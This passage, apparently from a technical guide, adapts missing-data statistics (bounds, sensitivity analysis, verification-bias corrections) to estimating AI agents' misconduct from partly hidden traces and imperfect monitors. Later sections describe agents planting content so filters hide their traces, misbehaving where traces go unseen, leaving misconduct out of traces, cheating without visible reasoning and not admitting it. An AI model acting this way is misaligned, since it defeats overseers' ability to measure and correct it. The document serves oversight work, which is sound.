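
That answer barely depends on assuming a normal distribution. If u had a uniform distribution instead, with misconduct still changing linearly with u, the estimate would again be 2.4%. But if only 40% and 10% of runs were visible, with the same two misconduct rates, the normal distribution would give 3.2% and the uniform one 4.0%. The assumed shape matters more when the overseer has to extrapolate further. Without a variable that affects visibility but not misconduct, the method relies entirely on the curvature of the Mills ratio, which is often so close to a straight line that the regression can't separate it from the effect of X.

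Real changes in display settings rarely allow such a clean comparison. Anthropic's default differs between older and newer Claude models, so a comparison across the change would mix the effects of the setting and the model. The default also concerns summaries, not raw traces. A usable change would have to apply to the same model at the same time, without changing how the model behaves or what work customers give the agent.

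### Shadow variables

A shadow variable has the opposite role to Heckman's display setting. It is associated with misconduct but, among runs with the same D and X, independent of visibility. Statisticians call this independence "exclusion". *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) gives the example of a parent's report on a child, which can serve as a shadow variable when some teachers' assessments are missing.

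The action monitor's flag led to the 5% estimate in the running example. The same calculation can be written as a pair of equations, which generalizes more easily. Let w₁ be the number of hidden runs with misconduct for each visible one, and w₀ the corresponding ratio for runs without misconduct. Counting the hidden runs that the monitor did and did not flag gives

30w₁ + 297w₀ = 398

30w₁ + 5,643w₀ = 3,602

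The solution is w₁ = 7.33 and w₀ = 0.60, so the 60 visible cases imply 440 hidden ones. *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) notes that a yes-or-no shadow variable is enough to identify the answer for a yes-or-no outcome such as misconduct.

These equations assume that the monitor raises false alarms equally often in visible and hidden runs. This assumption may fail if high-privilege runs look more suspicious, because they are hidden more often. Suppose the overseer splits the flags by task type and finds the following.

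| | Visible misconduct flagged | Other visible runs flagged | Hidden runs flagged | Implied hidden misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 11 of 22 | 251 of 5,478 | 71 of 1,500 | 5 |
| High-privilege | 19 of 38 | 46 of 462 | 327 of 2,500 | 195 |
| Ignoring task type | 30 of 60 | 297 of 5,940 | 398 of 4,000 | 440 |

Solving the equations separately for each task type gives 200 hidden cases and an overall rate of 2.6%, close to the weighted estimate. Most of the apparent excess came from a false-alarm rate of about 10% on high-privilege tasks, twice the rate on routine ones. If both types had the same false-alarm and catch rates, the estimate would have stayed at 5%.

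The agreement between 2.6% and 2.56% is weaker support than it looks. The calculation implies misconduct in 7.8% of hidden high-privilege runs, but the 95% confidence interval extends from near zero to about 15% because the monitor separates misconduct from ordinary behaviour only moderately well. Bücker's simulations show how much precision a weak shadow variable can lose. With 8,000 observations, a valid method produced a confidence set with two finite ends 88.5% of the time when the correlation between the shadow variable and the part of the outcome it tracked was 0.5, but only 6.8% of the time when the correlation was 0.05.

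*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* doesn't require the measurement to be informative enough to give a single answer. It keeps exclusion and calculates the range of averages that fit the equations. The researchers tested this on 3,300 customer-service conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5. They used language models to simulate which customers would leave a rating and to judge the conversations from the text. Adding these judgements cut the average width of the range by 89%, from 2.05 to 0.23. The midpoint of the range was also more accurate than Heckman's correction, but the Heckman comparison used the AI judgements themselves to model visibility, so it lacked the separate variable that method needs.

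Prompts that told the model to judge as a neutral service auditor gave narrower ranges than prompts that told it to imitate a particular customer, and yes-or-no questions about whether the problem was solved did best. A model imitating the customer could pick up personal traits that also affected whether the customer left a rating. For agents, the equivalent would be a narrow question about actions, such as whether the agent changed a test file, with no information about the customer. The experiment does not show that exclusion would hold for a developer's filter, because the researchers simulated customers who might not bother to leave a rating.

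A filter makes exclusion hard to satisfy. Bücker proves that if someone selects cases using a score built to predict the outcome, any characteristic that affects the score also affects selection, and so violates exclusion. In the bank's data, the four characteristics that passed a test of exclusion predicted default poorly, while the credit bureau score, the best predictor, clearly influenced acceptance. An earlier analysis, which Bücker co-wrote, used the number of months at the applicant's current address, which barely affected acceptance but also barely predicted default. The resulting estimate put good borrowers' odds of acceptance at 939 times those of bad borrowers, with a nominal 95% range from 1.6 to about 630,000.

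Similarly, if a developer hides traces from runs that its own action monitor scores as suspicious, the overseer cannot use that score as a shadow variable. A second monitor that responds to the same actions would fail too, unless X records the developer's score. Bücker's analysis suggests looking for a measurement that predicts misconduct in a way the developer's score can't represent. For instance, if the developer's monitor only adds up separate warning signs, a particular combination of individually innocent actions might qualify, but an overseer would need to know how the monitor works to argue that it does.

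## Bounds and sensitivity analysis for hidden runs

Reweighting gave a misconduct rate of 2.56% in the running example, but only by assuming that misconduct is as common in hidden runs as in visible runs of the same task type. An overseer who doubts this can calculate the full range of rates consistent with the visible runs, or vary the assumption step by step to see when the safety conclusion changes. Economists and medical statisticians developed these methods for surveys and clinical trials. The examples below apply them to hidden runs, using invented numbers.

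### Worst-case bounds

In the running example, the overseer found misconduct in 60 of the 6,000 visible runs, and another 4,000 runs are hidden. If all the hidden runs were clean, the agent misbehaved in 60 of 10,000 runs, or 0.6%. If they all contained misconduct, it misbehaved in 4,060, or 40.6%. The true rate must lie between these two figures.

The economist Charles Manski published the general argument in 1989 and built a wider theory on it in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003). With D for misconduct and R for visibility, the overall rate is

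P(D = 1) = P(D = 1 | R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(D = 1 | R = 0) × P(R = 0)

The overseer knows every term on the right except P(D = 1 | R = 0), the misconduct rate in hidden runs. Setting that rate to 0 and then to 1 gives the lower and upper bounds. The bounds differ by the share of runs that are hidden, here 40 percentage points. Collecting more runs would not narrow this gap unless the developer hid a smaller share.

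Recorded details such as task type narrow the overall range only when the overseer adds an assumption that uses them. Without one, the bounds are 0.3% to 21.7% for routine tasks and 1.3% to 84.6% for high-privilege tasks, and averaging these, weighted by number of runs, gives the same overall range as before, 0.6% to 40.6%.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give an extreme example from election polling. In May 2024, 54.4% of poll respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people polled had responded, so the bounds on his support were 0.7% and 99.4%. Pollsters reach a single figure by assuming that responses are missing at random, an assumption Dominitz and Manski do not find credible.

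Wide bounds can still support some conclusions. With 60 known cases in 10,000 runs, the agent would exceed a safety limit of 0.5% whatever the hidden runs contained. Showing that the agent is below a 5% limit is much harder, because the upper bound falls below 5% only if fewer than 440 of the runs are hidden.

### Adding assumptions

The overseer may have reason to think hidden runs are worse than visible ones. For example, a developer's filter may hide traces with suspicious content, or customers who misuse agents may turn off the display of traces. Economists use the term "monotonicity assumption" for an assumption that fixes the direction of a difference but not its size. The table shows how this and some other assumptions affect the range.

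| Assumption about hidden runs | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 40.6% |
| Misconduct at least as common as in visible runs of the same task type | 2.56% | 40.6% |
| The same, but at most 5 percentage points more common | 2.56% | 4.56% |
| Misconduct equally common within each task type, except in 300 runs that a filter hid | 2.33% | 5.33% |
| Misconduct equally common within each task type | 2.56% | 2.56% |

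Under the monotonicity assumption, the hidden runs contain at least the 196 cases implied by reweighting, so the reweighted estimate of 2.56% becomes the lower bound. The assumption doesn't change the upper bound, so it can help show that an agent is unsafe but not that it is safe.

If, however, a developer releases traces mainly from runs that someone has already reported, the visible runs are probably worse than the hidden ones. The range would then be 0.6% to 2.56%, with the reweighted estimate as the worst case. An overseer needs to know how the developer selects traces before assuming which group is worse.

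Dominitz and Manski favour bounded-variation assumptions, which limit how far the hidden and visible rates can differ. In the running example, each percentage point of allowed difference moves the overall rate by 0.4 points, because 40% of runs are hidden. A limit of 5 points in each task type therefore adds 2 points to the reweighted estimate. The resulting range depends on the 5-point limit, for which the visible runs provide no evidence. Stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

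Knowing why each trace is missing can justify a stronger assumption for some runs than for others. Jiang and Ding (2018), in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, used different types of missing data to narrow the bounds on HIV prevalence in Malawi. Suppose the developer hid 3,700 of the 4,000 traces because of customer contracts and the other 300, all high-privilege, because of a content filter. If the contracts are unrelated to misconduct within each task type, the overseer can apply the visible rates to the 3,700 runs, which gives about 173 hidden cases. With no assumption about the filter, the other 300 runs could contain anywhere from 0 to 300 cases. The overall rate is then between 2.33% and 5.33%, a range only 3 points wide.

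Random variation in visibility can also narrow the range. In the earlier example of a provider that randomly assigns its display default, 80% of runs in one half were visible and 2% of those contained misconduct, which gives bounds of 1.6% to 21.6%. In the other half, the figures were 30% and 1%, which gives bounds of 0.3% to 70.3%. If the setting doesn't affect behaviour, the true rate is the same in both halves and must lie in both ranges, so it is between 1.6% and 21.6%. Manski points out that data can refute an assumption of this kind. If the two ranges did not overlap, the overseer would know that the setting had changed the agent's behaviour or that the two halves had different work. Heckman's correction gave a single figure of 2.4% from the same data, so its extra precision came from its assumptions about unrecorded influences.

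### Sampling error

The bounds for the 10,000 runs have no sampling error, because the overseer has read every visible trace. But to learn how often the agent misbehaves in general, the overseer has to treat these runs as a sample, which makes each bound an estimate.

Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, worked out how much to add. A conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, leaving a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When the bounds are far apart, the true rate can be close to one bound or the other but not both, so an error is realistically possible at only one end. Imbens and Manski therefore allow the full 5% at each end, which reduces the margin to 1.645 standard errors. In the running example, the standard errors are 0.08 points for the lower bound and 0.49 for the upper:

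0.6% − 1.645 × 0.08 = 0.47%

40.6% + 1.645 × 0.49 = 41.4%

An interval designed to contain the whole range between the true bounds, not just the true rate, would run from 0.45% to 41.6%. With either kind of interval, sampling error adds about a point to a range that was already 40 points wide.

The shorter margin is too short when very few runs are hidden. The bounds then nearly meet, so the interval can miss the true rate on either side, and a nominal 95% interval may contain it only about 90% of the time. Imbens and Manski correct this with a multiplier that rises from 1.645 towards 1.96 as the hidden share shrinks. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that their general result relied on an unstated assumption about how precisely the width of the range can be estimated, and proposed an alternative interval. The difference matters little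 when 40% of runs are hidden, but it could matter for a developer that hides only a few.

### Ranking two models

Suppose the agent in the running example, Agent A, has a competitor, Agent B, which also made 10,000 runs. Of these, 9,000 are visible, and 270 of the visible runs contain misconduct.

| | Rate in visible runs | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1% | 0.6% | 40.6% |
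| Agent B | 3% | 2.7% | 12.7% |

Agent A's visible runs contain a third as much misconduct as Agent B's, but the two agents' ranges of possible misconduct rates overlap, so the overseer can't say which is safer. Agent B's true rate could be anywhere from 37.9 points lower than Agent A's to 12.1 points higher. To prove that Agent A is safer without further assumptions, its developer would have to reduce its hidden runs from 4,000 to fewer than 210. When misconduct is rare, even a small share of hidden runs can make two models impossible to rank.

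A customer may still have to choose one of them. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and two of them favour Agent B if the agents are equally useful. Under the maximin rule, the customer picks the agent with the better worst case, and Agent B's is 12.7%, compared with 40.6% for Agent A. Under the minimax-regret rule, the customer picks the agent that could turn out worse than the other by the smaller amount. Agent B could be worse by at most 12.1 points, and Agent A by at most 37.9. Dominitz and Manski stress that no rule is best in every situation. A customer who believed that traces were missing at random would choose Agent A, whose reweighted rate of 2.56% is below Agent B's 3%.

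### Multiplying the odds of misconduct

Most overseers would consider 40.6% far too pessimistic but would not want to rely on 2.56%. A sensitivity analysis covers the values in between. It assumes that, within each task type, the odds of misconduct in hidden runs are L times the odds in visible runs. The odds are the number of runs with misconduct divided by the number without.

The calculation for L = 2 starts with the visible high-privilege runs. Of these, 38 contain misconduct and 462 don't, so the odds are 38/462, or 0.082. Doubling gives 0.165, which corresponds to a rate of 0.165/1.165, or 14.1%. Applied to 2,500 hidden high-privilege runs, that rate gives 353 cases. The same steps turn the visible rate of 0.4% for routine tasks into 0.8%, which gives 12 cases in 1,500 hidden runs. With the 60 visible cases, the total is 425, or 4.25%. If v is the rate in visible runs of a given type,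 the rate in hidden runs of that type is

h = L × v / (1 − v + L × v)

| L | Misconduct in hidden routine runs | Misconduct in hidden high-privilege runs | Misconduct in all runs | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 6 | 190 | 256 | 2.56% |
| 2 | 12 | 353 | 425 | 4.25% |
| 2.5 | 15 | 426 | 501 | 5.01% |
| 3 | 18 | 495 | 573 | 5.73% |
| 10 | 58 | 1,128 | 1,246 | 12.5% |
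| Infinite | 1,500 | 2,500 | 4,060 | 40.6% |

The worst-case bounds are the two extremes of this table, and the reweighted estimate is the row where L = 1. Medical statisticians call L the informative missingness odds ratio, a name introduced in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials* (Higgins, White and Wood, 2008). They multiply odds instead of rates so that the resulting rate can't exceed 100%. Multiplying the 7.6% rate by 14, for example, would give 106%.

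L can also describe how strongly misconduct affects whether a run is visible. As *Participants' outcomes gone missing within a network of interventions* explains, analysts can define the ratio using either the outcome or the chance that it is missing. For a yes-or-no outcome within one task type, the two ratios are equal. L = 2.5 would mean that the developer hid 92% of high-privilege runs with misconduct and 82% of those without. Many overseers will find it easier to judge whether a filter could produce that difference than to judge an odds ratio.

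### The tipping point

Suppose a regulator has set a safety limit of 5%. The estimate crosses that limit at about L = 2.5, so this is the tipping point for concluding that the agent is acceptable. The overseer can report that the agent is acceptable if the odds of misconduct are less than about 2.5 times as high in hidden runs as in comparable visible ones, and leave readers to decide whether that condition is likely to hold.

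This tipping point doesn't account for sampling error. The visible high-privilege runs include only 38 cases, and L magnifies any error in their rate. At L = 2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.1% to 5.4%. Its upper end first reaches the limit when L is about 1.8. Higgins and colleagues warn against treating filled-in outcomes as real observations. Doing that here would shrink the interval at L = 2 to between 3.9% and 4.6%, as if the overseer had read all 10,000 traces.

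The tipping point also depends on which facts the overseer has recorded. Without the task type, the visible rate is 1%, and L has to reach about 12 before the overall rate is 5%. This tipping point and the 2.5 calculated with the task type both correspond to the same 440 hidden cases, so the higher value does not indicate a larger safety margin. Much of the factor of 12 comes from the developer hiding high-privilege runs more often, which the overseer would have seen by recording the task type. A tipping point therefore means little unless the overseer states which runs the analysis treats as comparable.

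L can differ between task types. If it stays at 1 for routine tasks, it must reach about 2.6 for high-privilege tasks before the estimate crosses the limit. If it stays at 1 for high-privilege tasks, it must reach about 50 for routine ones, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the hidden high-privilege runs. An analyst can plot every combination of the two values and draw a line where the conclusion changes. *A general method for elicitation, imputation, and sensitivity analysis* includes such a plot for a smoking trial, showing the treatment effect at different quit rates among people who did not respond.

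Comparisons between models have tipping points too. Agent A looks safer at L = 1, using the same L for both agents and no breakdown by task type for Agent B. The order reverses at about L = 1.3 because Agent A has four times as many hidden runs. The ranking is weak evidence of which agent is safer, since such a small change in L can reverse it.

The economists Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*, vary a related measure, k, which can be read as the share of missing cases that the observed ones do not represent. These unrepresented cases can take any value, while the other missing cases follow the observed pattern. In the running example, the overall rate could reach 5% if 6.4% of hidden runs were unrepresented and all of those contained misconduct. This measure may suit an overseer who worries more about a small group of very bad runs than about a general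 difference between hidden and visible runs.

### Origins in clinical trials

The method descends from two earlier statistical approaches to missing data. In the 1990s, Roderick Little developed pattern-mixture models, which describe the outcome separately for people with observed and missing data and then average the groups. The calculation with L is a simple case, with visible and hidden runs as the two patterns. Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins (1999) instead let a patient's chance of dropping out of a trial depend on the unseen outcome, fixed the strength of that dependence at a series of values, and recalculated the result for each.

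In *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data*, Jackson, White and colleagues (2014) worked through an example that closely resembles the one with task types. In one group of an internet-based smoking trial called iQuit, 65 of 131 people reported whether they smoked, and 41 of those 65 (63%) said they did. Multiplying the odds of smoking by 2.7 gave a rate of 82% among those who did not report. In a second group, the same multiplier raised the rate from 80% to 92%. The smoking rate for everyone in the treatment arm, with and without reported outcomes, was then 85%.

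In clinical trials, a sensitivity analysis can show that a finding is robust. Higgins and colleagues combined 17 trials of haloperidol, a drug for schizophrenia. Among patients with known outcomes, improvement was 1.57 times as common with the drug as with a placebo. Doubling the assumed odds of improvement among missing patients in both groups lowered the ratio to 1.42, and halving them raised it to 1.70. The 95% confidence interval included a ratio of 1, meaning no benefit, only in the most extreme case, where every missing patient on the drug failed to improve and every missing patient on the placebo improved. But only two of the trials had substantial missing data, so an overseer missing 40% of all traces should expect less stable conclusions.

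Official guidance has made this kind of analysis a normal part of drug testing. In 2010, a panel of the US National Research Council recommended that sensitivity analyses be part of the primary reporting of clinical trials. ICH E9(R1), a 2019 guideline from the international body that harmonizes standards for drug regulators, calls for researchers to examine how far their conclusions depend on assumptions, including those about missing data. Researchers plan these analyses before they see the results. An overseer of AI agents should likewise set the safety limit and the range of L in advance, because anyone who chooses the range afterwards can end it just short of the tipping point.

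### The objection that nobody knows L

The visible runs contain no information about L, so a critic can say that the method replaces one untestable assumption with a list of them. Outside evidence can sometimes narrow the list. *An exploration of the missing data mechanism* (Jackson, Mason and colleagues, 2012) examines possible evidence of this kind from iQuit, a smoking cessation trial in which 59% of participants had no recorded outcome. Researchers in smoking cessation often assume that everyone who fails to report is still smoking, which amounts to an infinite L. Trial staff had phoned each participant up to ten times, often sent a final email, and recorded how many attempts each response took.

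Jackson and colleagues used these records to model the people who never responded. They estimated that 14% to 19% of them had quit, compared with 22% of those who responded. The odds of smoking were therefore about 1.2 to 1.8 times as high among those who never responded. The evidence for a difference was weak, and the result depends on the model, but it did not support the assumption that all of them still smoked.

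An overseer could collect similar evidence by requesting hidden traces in several rounds. Suppose the developer releases some high-privilege traces only after a second request, and 12% of them contain misconduct, compared with 7.6% of those already visible. The odds of misconduct are then about 1.7 times as high in the late releases. That ratio would be a reasonable starting point for L if the traces the developer never releases resemble the late ones. If the developer is holding back the worst traces, L would be higher.

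Separate records provide a better check. Kline and Santos compared a 1973 US earnings survey with tax records, which showed what many people without valid survey answers had earned. People with very high or very low earnings were the most likely to lack valid answers, and the pattern varied considerably between demographic groups. For agents, the equivalent would be system logs that reveal some kinds of misconduct in every run. An overseer could use them to calculate L exactly for those kinds. Using the same value for deception or deliberate underperformance would need a further argument, because the logs may not reveal either.

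Figures borrowed from other settings can also give false confidence. In *The proportion of chronic periprosthetic joint infection patients with Candida isolates*, Osifo, Santana and colleagues (2026) used published rates (which they called odds ratios but applied directly) to estimate how many fungal infections of artificial joints had gone unrecorded. This raised their estimate of the share of infections involving *Candida* from 2.1% to 5.1%. More than half of the adjustment came from infections with several microbes whose species the original studies had not reported. For these infections, they used an average *Candida* rate of 21%, drawn from five studies whose rates ranged from 5% to 78%. An overseer who takes L from other models or companies should use the full range of the evidence in the analysis.

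When no data exist, researchers can ask experts for estimates. *Dealing with missing outcome data in meta‐analysis* recommends this for medical trials, where clinicians may know why patients leave. The people who know most about hidden traces usually work for the developer, which has an interest in a low estimate. Dominitz and Manski are sceptical of a related practice, assigning probabilities to different assumptions about the missing data, because analysts often have little basis for choosing those probabilities.

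The other reply to the critic is that nobody needs to know L to use a tipping point. Kline and Santos make this argument for their own measure and compare it with the p-value, which readers can judge by their own standard of evidence. An overseer can therefore report 2.5 without claiming that the true value is 1 or 2, and readers who disagree about L can still agree on what would change the conclusion.

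This reply works well when the tipping point is far outside any plausible range, or when the conclusion is the same across that range. It is less helpful in the running example, where an L of 2.5 requires the developer to have hidden 92% of high-privilege runs with misconduct and 82% of those without it. Even a crude filter could do that, so the visible runs don't establish a rate below 5%. This conclusion is still more informative than reporting 2.56%, and it shows that the overseer most needs evidence about the hidden high-privilege runs.

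### Deliberate hiding

Patients who drop out of medical trials are rarely trying to mislead the statistician, so assuming a moderate difference between missing and observed outcomes is usually sensible. That assumption is much harder to defend if a developer's filter removes traces because they contain misconduct.

Suppose the agent misbehaved in 500 of 10,000 runs, and the filter hid 495 of those along with 3,505 clean runs. The overseer sees 5 cases in 6,000 visible runs. Without a breakdown by task type, assuming L = 3 (the odds of misconduct are three times as high in hidden runs as in visible ones) gives an overall rate of 0.15%, although the true rate is 5%. The estimate reaches a 5% limit only at about L = 169. That is the true value of L here, because the filter hid 99% of the runs with misconduct and 37% of the rest, but an overseer who didn't know this would find such a high threshold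 very reassuring. If the filter had hidden all 500, the visible rate would be zero, and every finite value of L would give an overall rate of zero.

A high tipping point can therefore mean that the agent is safe or that the hiding is effective. The worst-case bounds do not have this weakness, because they contain the true rate however the developer chose which traces to hide. With the 5 visible cases, they would be 0.05% to 40.05%.

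An overseer who knows which traces the filter hid can use both methods. In the earlier example, the filter hid 300 high-privilege traces, and the other 3,700 were missing because of customers' contracts. Setting L = 2 for those 3,700 runs and allowing any misconduct rate in the other 300 gives a range of 3.8% to 6.8%. If the developer won't say which traces the filter hid, the overseer has no group of runs to which a moderate L clearly applies and has to use the full bounds. Random samples of the hidden traces would narrow those bounds even when the filter targets misconduct.

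An agent might also influence which of its traces are visible. If it learned that a filter hides traces with certain content, it could add that content to the traces it wanted to hide. It could also misbehave only in situations where its traces are usually hidden. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies a similar problem in safety tests, with a model that misbehaves only in response to triggers that are rare in testing and common in use. If an evaluator draws so few test cases that the expected number of triggers among them is at most 1/6, every estimation method has a case in which its average error is at least about a fifth of the extra risk the triggers cause. The theorem concerns test inputs, but the same difficulty arises with hidden traces if the visible runs contain almost none of the situations in which the agent misbehaves.

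Even the worst-case bounds assume that the overseer has judged the visible runs correctly. At the 60% mention rate used earlier, the bounds shift to 1% and 41%. If the agent can keep misconduct out of a visible trace, and the overseer has no other evidence, any of the 5,940 apparently clean runs could also involve misconduct. The lower bound of 0.6% still holds, because it counts only the 60 confirmed cases, but the upper bound rises to 100%.

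## Measuring a monitor's catch rate when few traces are read

The examples so far assume that the overseer read every visible trace. A safety team with thousands of runs and a handful of readers will mostly open the runs its monitor has flagged. The team learns a lot about false alarms but very little about missed misconduct, because the misses are in runs that nobody opens, so a catch rate calculated from only the runs it has read will usually be too high.

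### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. A biopsy establishes whether a man has cancer, but doctors recommend one only if his PSA level is above a threshold. Few men below the threshold have a biopsy, so the cancers that the test misses rarely enter the data.

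In a new set of 10,000 runs, again with invented numbers, all the traces are visible, but the overseer has time to read only 690 of them.

| | Runs | Traces read | Misconduct found | Estimated misconduct in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 200 | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 490 | 4 | 80 |
| All | 10,000 | 690 | 84 | 160 |

The monitor flagged 80 of the 84 runs in which readers found misconduct, an apparent catch rate of 95%. But the readers opened every flagged run and only a random one in twenty of the others. The 4 missed cases they found therefore represent about 80 missed cases in total, so the monitor caught 80 of roughly 160, or 50%. If the readers had opened only flagged runs, the apparent catch rate would have been 100% however many cases the monitor missed.

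The apparent false-alarm rate is also too high. Of the 606 clean runs that people read, the monitor had flagged 120, or 20%. Of the estimated 9,840 clean runs in the whole set, it flagged the same 120, or 1.2%.

The share of flags that are correct, 80 of 200, needs no adjustment. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that this kind of figure is unbiased if the decision to check a case depends only on the test result, but becomes biased if other information influences that decision. For example, a team that read only the 50 most alarming of its 200 flags and confirmed 40 could not assume that 80% of the other 150 were also correct.

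### The Begg–Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Let T be 1 if the monitor flagged a run and 0 otherwise, with D standing for misconduct as before. The catch rate is P(T = 1 | D = 1), but an overseer who chooses runs by their flags learns the reverse, the chance of misconduct given the flag. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

catch rate = P(D = 1 | T = 1) × P(T = 1) ÷ [P(D = 1 | T = 1) × P(T = 1) + P(D = 1 | T = 0) × P(T = 0)]

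The monitor's log gives P(T = 1) and P(T = 0) for all runs. The other two terms are the misconduct rates in flagged and unflagged runs, and the correction estimates each from the runs that people read. In the example they are 80/200 and 4/490:

catch rate = (0.4 × 0.02) ÷ (0.4 × 0.02 + 0.00816 × 0.98) = 0.008 ÷ 0.016 = 50%

This is inverse probability weighting again, with a weight of 1 for each flagged run and 20 for each unflagged run that someone read. Cronin and Vickers apply the correction to a hypothetical cancer scan. It lowers the scan's estimated sensitivity from 91% to 57% and raises its estimated specificity from 58% to 91%.

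The formula assumes that, among flagged runs and among unflagged runs, the ones people read are as likely to contain misconduct as the ones they don't. In Rubin's terms, the missing human verdicts are missing at random given the monitor's flag. If the choice of runs also depends on recorded facts such as task type, the overseer can stratify by those facts as well as by the flag. Randomly choosing which unflagged runs to read makes the assumption true.

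If readers choose which unflagged runs to read, the corrected catch rate can be too low or too high. If they open runs that look odd, they will probably find more misconduct than a random sample would contain, and the corrected rate will be too low. If they prefer short traces because these are quicker to read, they may find less, and the rate will be too high.

The correction also works for several monitors. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for three screening tests that was developed for a prostate cancer study. If one monitor reads actions and another reads traces, the overseer would estimate the misconduct rate for each of the four combinations of verdicts. The runs that neither monitor flagged are normally the largest group and the one a safety team has least reason to inspect.

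### The effect of a few missed cases

The corrected catch rate of 50% depends on finding 4 cases among 490 runs, and another sample of that size could easily have contained more or fewer. The 95% confidence interval for the proportion of missed cases is about 0.2% to 2.1%, or about 22 to 204 of the 9,800 unflagged runs. The catch rate could therefore be anywhere from about 28% to 79%.

| Missed cases found in 490 runs | Estimated missed cases in 9,800 runs | Corrected catch rate |
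|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 20 | 80% |
| 2 | 40 | 67% |
| 4 | 80 | 50% |
| 6 | 120 | 40% |
| 8 | 160 | 33% |

If the monitor missed 80 cases, a random sample of 490 runs would contain at most one of them about one time in twelve. The overseer would then report a catch rate of at least 80%. A sample with no missed cases gives an estimate of 100%, but is still compatible with about 60 misses and a catch rate of 57%.

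Cronin and Vickers found published medical results that were just as fragile. A study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Of its 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination, and none of the examined participants who had tested negative had the disease. One missed case among them would have cut the sensitivity to 70%. By contrast, a heart-disease study found 32 missed cases, and its sensitivity would have changed little if it had found 25 (68%) or 40 (62%).

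Their simulations suggest that the number of missed cases found matters more than the number of people checked. When 10% of 5,000 simulated patients had the definitive test, the corrected estimates of accuracy were about right on average, but nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. Checking 60% of patients raised this to 93%. But when the 60% included almost nobody with a low test score, the group containing the missed cases, the figure fell to 67%.

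An overseer can try to find more misses by reading a larger share of the runs where misconduct seems likely, but each miss found among the other runs then counts for more in the estimate. Suppose the monitor caught 80 cases, and 800 of the 9,800 unflagged runs are high-privilege. The overseer reads 400 of those and 90 of the 9,000 routine ones. If the overseer finds 4 misses, all in high-privilege runs, each stands for 2 runs, and the estimated catch rate is 80 of 88, or 91%. If one of the 4 is in a routine run, it stands for 100, and the estimate falls to 80 of 186, or 43%.

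### When reading the trace gives the wrong answer

The correction assumes that a careful reading of the raw trace correctly shows whether a run involved misconduct. Statisticians call such a check a reference standard, and call it imperfect if it is sometimes wrong. Reading a trace is imperfect because the trace may omit the misconduct, and the reader may misjudge what it includes. The effect on the estimated catch rate depends on which runs are misjudged.

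| How reading performs | Misconduct in flagged runs | Misconduct in unflagged runs | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Finds 80% of misconduct in all runs | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Finds 90% in flagged runs and 50% in unflagged runs | 89 | 160 | 36% |
| Misses another 80 cases that the monitor also missed | 80 | 160 | 33% |
| Wrongly finds misconduct in 1 of every 200 clean runs | 79 | 31 | 72% |

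If readers miss the same share of misconduct in flagged and unflagged runs, the errors don't affect the catch rate. The overall misconduct rate still changes, from 1.6% to 2% in the second row.

That even pattern is unlikely when the monitor also reads traces. Misconduct described plainly in a trace is easy for both the monitor and a person to catch, while misconduct left out of the trace will probably get past both. The unflagged runs would then contain most of the cases that readers can't recognize, as in the third row. The fourth row is the extreme case, with 80 cases that appear nowhere in the traces. Reading all 9,800 unflagged runs would remove the sampling error but would not reveal those cases, so the overseer would be confident in a catch rate of 50% when the true rate was 33%.

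Evidence from real tests makes it plausible that a monitor and a human reader would miss many of the same runs if both worked from the traces. In the cybersecurity tasks described in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much reasoning to write before each action, rarely wrote any before the action that counted as cheating. Asking models afterwards was not a reliable substitute for reading the traces, because they didn't consistently admit to what they had done.

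The best remedy is a check that fails for different reasons. AISI's monitor read actions as well as reasoning. An overseer could also inspect the files' final state or look for complaints from the people affected. For misconduct defined by what the agent knew or intended, there may be no such check.

False accusations have the opposite effect. A reader who wrongly reports misconduct in 1 of every 200 clean runs would produce between 2 and 3 of the 4 apparent misses. Correcting for this with the Rogan–Gladen formula lowers the estimated number of missed cases from 80 to about 31 and raises the estimated catch rate to 72%. A second reader should therefore check every apparent miss, which takes little time when there are only 4.

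A different bias arises when people check the flagged runs and a less reliable method checks the rest. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this differential verification and describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive X-ray of their blood vessels, and the researchers relied on follow-up for the other 74. Using the better check for positive results tends to make a test look both more sensitive and more specific than it is.

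Overseers of AI agents have a strong incentive to do the same, by having people read the flagged runs and an AI model read the rest. If the AI reader found only half of the 80 missed cases, the catch rate would appear to be 80 of 120, or 67%. METR relied on AI readers when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the doubts METR's investigators still had about whether those readers' reports were truthful. An AI reader built from the same model as the monitor is a particularly poor check, since it may overlook the same things.

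### From automated flag to human reader

Monitoring systems usually send people only the small part of the record that looks suspicious. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

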